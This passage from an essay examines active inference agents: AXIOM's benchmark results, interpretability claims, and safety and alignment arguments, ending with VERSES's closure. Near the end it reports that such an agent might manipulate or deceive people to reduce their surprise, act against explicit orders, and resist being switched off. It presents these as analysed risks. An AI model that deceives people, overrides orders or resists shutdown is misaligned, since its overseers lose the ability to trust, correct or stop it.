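VERSES AI, the company where Friston was then chief scientist, avoided neural networks altogether in AXIOM, an agent it released in 2025. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built it from four mixture models, which explain data by assigning each item to one of several clusters:

- The slot model groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
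- The identity model sorts the objects into types, so that what the agent learns about one applies to others like it.
- The transition model describes movement using a shared set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing.
- The recurrent model predicts the reward and which pattern of movement comes next, based on the action, the object's type and position, and the nearest other object.

AXIOM learns from one frame at a time. It adds a cluster when no existing one explains the data well enough, and every 500 frames it checks whether it can merge any clusters in the recurrent model. It chooses actions by simulating possible sequences of them and picking the sequence with the lowest expected free energy.

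Heins and colleagues also created the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which consists of ten simple games with single-coloured objects. Each agent played for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game. The baselines were DreamerV3 and BBF, a reinforcement learner designed to learn from little data without a world model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total reward over the seeds.

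| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
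| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

In the paper's table, AXIOM has the highest mean in six games, ties for the highest in two, and comes last on Cross and Drive, although according to the text it matches or beats both baselines in every game. It wins by very wide margins on Gold and Hunt, where the baselines hardly score in 10,000 steps. Both baselines improve with more training.

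AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF, which doesn't plan, and 221 for DreamerV3. Planning adds 252 to 534 milliseconds, so AXIOM's total time per step is longer than either of those figures.

AXIOM's mean score rose in eight of the ten games when the information gain term was removed, so curiosity doesn't explain its high scores. Most of the changes are no larger than the spread between seeds, but the gains on Cross and Drive are clearly bigger. Without the term, AXIOM goes from last to first on both, and beats the two baselines on every game except Bounce, where the term seems to help. Heins and colleagues explain that the term draws the agent to informative states that carry a penalty. In 10,000 steps, the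 agent may not have time to make up the reward it loses while learning.

Heins and colleagues designed the games so that success wouldn't depend on exploration, so the games are not a demanding test of it. AXIOM's advantage probably comes mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects, which suit games made of simple moving shapes. Merging clusters also matters, since without it the score falls from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. Heins and colleagues accept that having to engineer the assumptions about objects by hand is a limitation, and they leave more complex games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work.

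### A test of curiosity that language models now pass

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of exploration. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trying things. According to the technology news site Diginomica, Friston presented it in March 2026 as a test of curiosity that language models fail. The scores at the time supported his claim. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark that month and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every environment, while frontier models scored below 1%.

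By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So language models can do well on the test Friston chose to illustrate their lack of curiosity, but their scores don't show how well an active inference agent would do on the same games.

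## Are they easier to interpret, and does that make them safe?

An agent that performs no better than its rivals could still be worth using if people can see why it acts as it does. This is easy in the two-door room, where the agent's belief is a labelled number (0.9 for "food on the left"), its preferences are a short list, and its scores show how close it came to choosing the other door. Friston and several co-authors argue that active inference agents can be inspected in this way by design, and that this helps make them safe.

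### Agents that report on themselves

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, propose an agent that can explain its own decisions. The group includes Friston. Because the agent's generative model has labelled variables, an auditor can look up what it believes and how confident it is. The proposal then arranges the agent in three levels:

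- The lowest level infers the state of the world and chooses actions.
- The middle level treats those inferences as data and controls attention, which means how much weight the agent gives to each source of evidence.
- The top level infers what the agent is attending to.

In the design Albarracin and colleagues propose, a language model would turn the results into ordinary sentences. They ran no experiment, but as proof of concept they cite a 2019 model by Smith and colleagues that could report its own emotional states. They also describe language models as black boxes, yet their design relies on one for its explanations. The language model could give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the agent's beliefs, and an auditor would notice only by reading those beliefs directly.

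Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), again including Friston, claim in *Active Inference* that active inference agents expose their uncertainty and the alternatives they weighed, so an observer can follow the chain from beliefs to preferences, scores and action. If the agent does something odd, the cause must be a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a mistaken assumption in the model, which the observer can look for.

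Their example is a small T-maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and calculated its "empowerment", a measure of how much control its actions give it over what it will observe next. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 after the agent enters an arm and is trapped there, and 1.585 bits after it visits the cue. These numbers don't measure how well anyone understands the agent. Neither group tested whether people predict an agent's behaviour better when they can see its beliefs and scores.

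### Named variables and learned ones

Both proposals rely on structured models, in which a designer has decided what each variable means. A deep active inference agent learns most of its hidden variables from data. Its encoder might output a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.1 for the sixth variable, which specifies a belief precisely, but nobody knows what that variable represents. In Ueltzhöffer's mountain car agent, only the hidden variable for the car's position had a meaning fixed in advance, and the agent learned the others.

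Some of the theory's developers accept this limit. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues consider using neural networks to represent complicated movement, but conclude that this "would likely hinder interpretability". They prefer to combine simple pieces. For example, a model of a pool table can have one rule for a ball rolling freely and another for a ball bouncing off a wall, and a person can inspect each rule. AXIOM follows this approach, with readable variables for each object's position and colour.

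How easily people can interpret an agent depends on what its neural networks do. If a designer names the variables and uses a network only to speed up inference, people can still read the agent's belief about where a ball is, but not how the network computed it from the camera image. If networks also define the hidden states and the transitions between them, the belief has no plain meaning. A decoder's pictures help a little. Someone could see from them that Fujii and Murata's robot predicted it would place a ball it wasn't holding, but not why.

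Ordinary networks have also become easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the activity inside a small language model into features that people could often understand.

Interpretability can help with safety by letting people find a bad goal or a false belief before the agent acts on it. The developers of active inference make three further arguments that the agents are safe, based on how they represent goals, treat risk and could learn what people want.

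### Goals written into the model

According to Da Costa and colleagues in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, users can write an agent's goals explicitly into its world model, and any difference in behaviour between two agents comes from a difference in their models. But a reward function is also an explicit goal, so any advantage of active inference must come from what happens after someone writes the goal down.

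*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides misalignment into specification failures, in which people fail to state what they want, and generalisation failures, in which the system learns to pursue something other than the stated goal. Explicit preferences could reduce generalisation failures. An agent that plans uses its explicit preferences every time it chooses an action, whereas a trained policy may have learned a different goal that also earned reward in training. Deep agents lose some of this protection when they act through a policy network, or when their preferences concern learned variables whose meaning nobody has checked.

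Explicit preferences don't prevent specification failures, because somebody still has to choose the right ones. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers have largely overlooked how to do this. They compared four agents in a small grid world, with either a strong or a weak preference for the goal, and with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions changed the environment, so a designer's choice of preferences also affects what an agent learns.

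A fixed list of preferences is too rigid for many real situations. In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) suggest making preferences depend on context, which the agent has to infer. In their simulation, a self-driving car is in a lane beside a solid line when an emergency vehicle needs to pass. Under the traffic code, the car must normally stay in its lane, but the duty to give way can override that rule. The model stores a separate set of preferences for each legal context, so the agent can prefer to stay in its lane in one context and to cross the line in another. This "safety valve", as Constant and colleagues call it, lets designers express exceptions, but they still have to write each one, and an agent that misreads the context will confidently apply the wrong rule.

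Designers could also copy preferences from people instead of writing them. In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a defender of the principle proposed recording which actions people take in some area of work and what results they get. An agent would learn to reproduce both by minimising Millidge and colleagues' free energy of the expected future. A second agent would then aim for slightly better results while keeping the same mix of actions, so it would have no reason to do anything drastic. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote the post, replied that most human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about. He added that an advanced AI would be most useful for producing new results, such as inventions, which no record of human behaviour contains.

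Da Costa and colleagues also argue that any reinforcement learner meeting their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. The main assumption is that a detailed enough description of the environment determines everything the agent does. This weakens the safety case, because a dangerous reinforcement learner that meets the assumptions has an equally dangerous active inference equivalent, so describing an agent as "active inference" doesn't show that it is safe. The translation might still be useful if it revealed the dangerous preferences. But Da Costa and colleagues show only that suitable preferences exist, without giving a practical way to find them, and the preferences could be as hard to read as the original network's weights.

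In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Byrnes makes a related objection to the principle itself. He argues that it is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, so it can't explain how a particular system works. His example is a thermostat, which the principle can describe as predicting that a room will stay warm. If the thermostat sticks, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater starts, Byrnes expects that people who think in terms of feedback will easily work out what happens, while people who think in terms of predictions will struggle. He believes the same is true of reinforcement learners.

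*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) dismisses Byrnes's arguments as either invalid or too weak to justify abandoning the principle. Its author adds, in the comments on Byrnes's post, that active inference, unlike the principle, assumes that agents have beliefs about the future and act to minimise expected free energy. This is a good answer to the charge that active inference is empty, but it also means any safety benefit has to come from those extra assumptions.

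### Does expected free energy make agents cautious?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* argues that it does. The risk term becomes very large if the agent expects something its preferences make extremely improbable. The paper illustrates this with another T-maze, in which one arm pays $1,000 per step, the other loses $1,000 per step, and a cue shows which is which. The agent has two steps. Visiting the cue first guarantees $1,000, while trying an arm first leads to either $2,000 or nothing. Both options average $1,000, but Da Costa and colleagues report that an active inference agent chooses the cue, whereas an agent that maximises reward plus information gain has no reason to avoid the gamble.

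Expected free energy favors the cue only if the agent's designer makes the loss count for more than the gain. If the log preferences equal the payoffs, the average log preference is zero both for trying an arm and for visiting the cue. Both moves also reveal where the money is, so their information gain is equal and their scores tie. The tie remains if the preferences are attached to hidden states, as they are in the paper.

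Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximiser would make the same choices as their agent if the designer raised the loss to $1,001 and charged $1 for staying in the middle. They object that such adjustments are arbitrary and become impractical in complex environments. But designers have to make the same kind of adjustment when they choose preference probabilities.

How strongly the agent avoids a catastrophe depends on the size of those probabilities. If a designer gives a catastrophe a preference probability of one in a million and gives the normal outcome nearly all the rest, a 1% chance of catastrophe adds a penalty of 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.138 nats. The cue in the two-door room provided 0.368 nats of information, so the agent would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe to see it. To reverse that choice, the designer would have to lower the preference probability to about one in ten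 quadrillion. Setting it to zero would make the penalty infinite, but if the agent's model gave every action some tiny chance of catastrophe, every action would score equally badly. AXIOM made a mild version of the same trade-off when it was drawn to informative states that carried a penalty.

Caution also depends on the agent's model, since an agent can't avoid a danger it doesn't predict. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues reply that the agent will explore to improve its model. They expect it to focus on reducing ambiguity in a new environment until it knows enough to minimise risk. This exploration is harmless if an AI assistant asks the user to clarify a request, but a robot might try something it doesn't yet know is dangerous. Kouw and colleagues tested a simulated robot that moved gently while it was uncertain, which is the best evidence for this kind of caution. However, that robot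 judged its own uncertainty accurately, and an agent that is confidently wrong would have no reason to slow down.

### Alignment as meeting expectations

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* offers a way for agents to learn what people want. It defines a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's model of the world, and harm as the negative:

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

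Here d is the information available to the person, so harm is the same quantity as surprise. An AI is aligned with someone if its behaviour is unsurprising under that person's model. To achieve this, the AI would infer the person's model from what they do and then act to fulfil the preferences in it.

The paper uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as an illustration. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues turn it into an expected free energy in which the only thing the agent cares about is a person's level of harm, h:

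G(π) = D_KL(q(h|π) ‖ p_C(h)) + E[−ln p(o|h)]

The designer chooses preferences p_C(h) that make low harm much more probable than high harm. The first term favours actions that keep harm low, and the second favours actions that show the agent how the person is doing. The other two laws, obeying orders and protecting itself, should follow without further programming, because the agent would learn that disobedience surprises people and that it has to keep existing to prevent harm.

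The weak point is the definition of harm. Byrnes notes that people can expect something without wanting it, or want it without expecting it. A prisoner might expect a beating each day with probability 0.9. If the prisoner's model contains only predictions, a beating counts as 0.105 nats of harm and a day without one as 2.303 nats, so an agent that minimised this quantity would keep the beatings going.

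Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues could answer that they mean a model of how things should ideally go from the person's point of view, so a beating would be very improbable under it. This removes the absurd result, but the AI then has to work out which of a person's expectations are preferences and which are only predictions. Wilson and colleagues keep the two apart in their agents, and so do van Oostrum and colleagues. Separating them in another person is harder, because behaviour depends on both. The defender who proposed copying human behaviour raises this problem as a criticism of reinforcement learning. If a model of someone fails to predict what they do, it may be wrong about their beliefs or about their rewards, and you can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

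An AI that identified someone's preferences correctly could still fail to make them better off. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences and well-being often diverge, since users may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding. An AI that matched such preferences would count as aligned under this definition.

An agent could also reduce surprise by changing the person instead of the world. It might lower someone's standards or steer them into a dull, predictable life. The paper concedes that a benevolent agent may deceive or manipulate people if that improves their measured well-being. A designer could make the agent judge every action by the person's current preferences. That would remove the incentive to change those preferences, but the agent might then hold people to old preferences after they had sincerely changed their minds.

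Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues raise several problems themselves. A rock at rest is unsurprising, so it counts as "aligned" even though it helps no one. An agent that understands people well could use that understanding against them, so empathy alone doesn't guarantee safety. Their agent would also do what it judged best for people, even against their explicit orders. Together with its learned habit of protecting itself, this could lead it to resist being switched off. The researchers suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough, but don't say how to measure this. Someone must also decide how an agent that serves many people should weigh harm to one person against harm to another, which the researchers leave open as an ethical and social question.

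They present all this as a way of thinking about alignment, not a design to build. The approach needs agents that can represent other agents whose models differ from their own, and they say nobody has developed this capability yet.

### What VERSES claimed, and why it closed

VERSES made much stronger claims about the safety of its agents. The *R&D Overview* on its website credits active inference agents with "explainability and intrinsic safety". It says their decisions will be "auditable by design" because the models use explicit labels, and that the agents "maximize safety at all levels". It cites no safety tests. Its roadmap leaves agents that can take a human's perspective, and so act considerately towards people, to a later stage of development. The company was therefore advertising intrinsic safety before it had built the ability that its own researchers' alignment proposal depends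 on.

VERSES also worked with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) on open standards for governing AI. Albarracin and colleagues, all affiliated with VERSES, declared their contributions to the IEEE's Spatial Web working group as a conflict of interest. They hoped its standards would give agents a common way to describe objects and their relationships, so that larger systems could also be explained. Shared labels would make structured models easier to audit, but they can't give meaning to the variables inside a neural encoder or show that an agent's goals are good.

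The company launched its main product, Genius, in April 2025. On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it was ending its AI research and development and had accepted Friston's resignation. It blamed limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Its chief executive said that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed.

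VERSES's closure is not evidence against active inference, since none of the reasons the company gave involved a failed test of the theory or of its agents' safety, and young companies often run out of money before their products are ready. The product's state does suggest that the technology was further from commercial use than the company had hoped. Commercial success wouldn't have confirmed the safety claims either, since customers could have paid for useful predictions without anyone checking whether the agents were safe.
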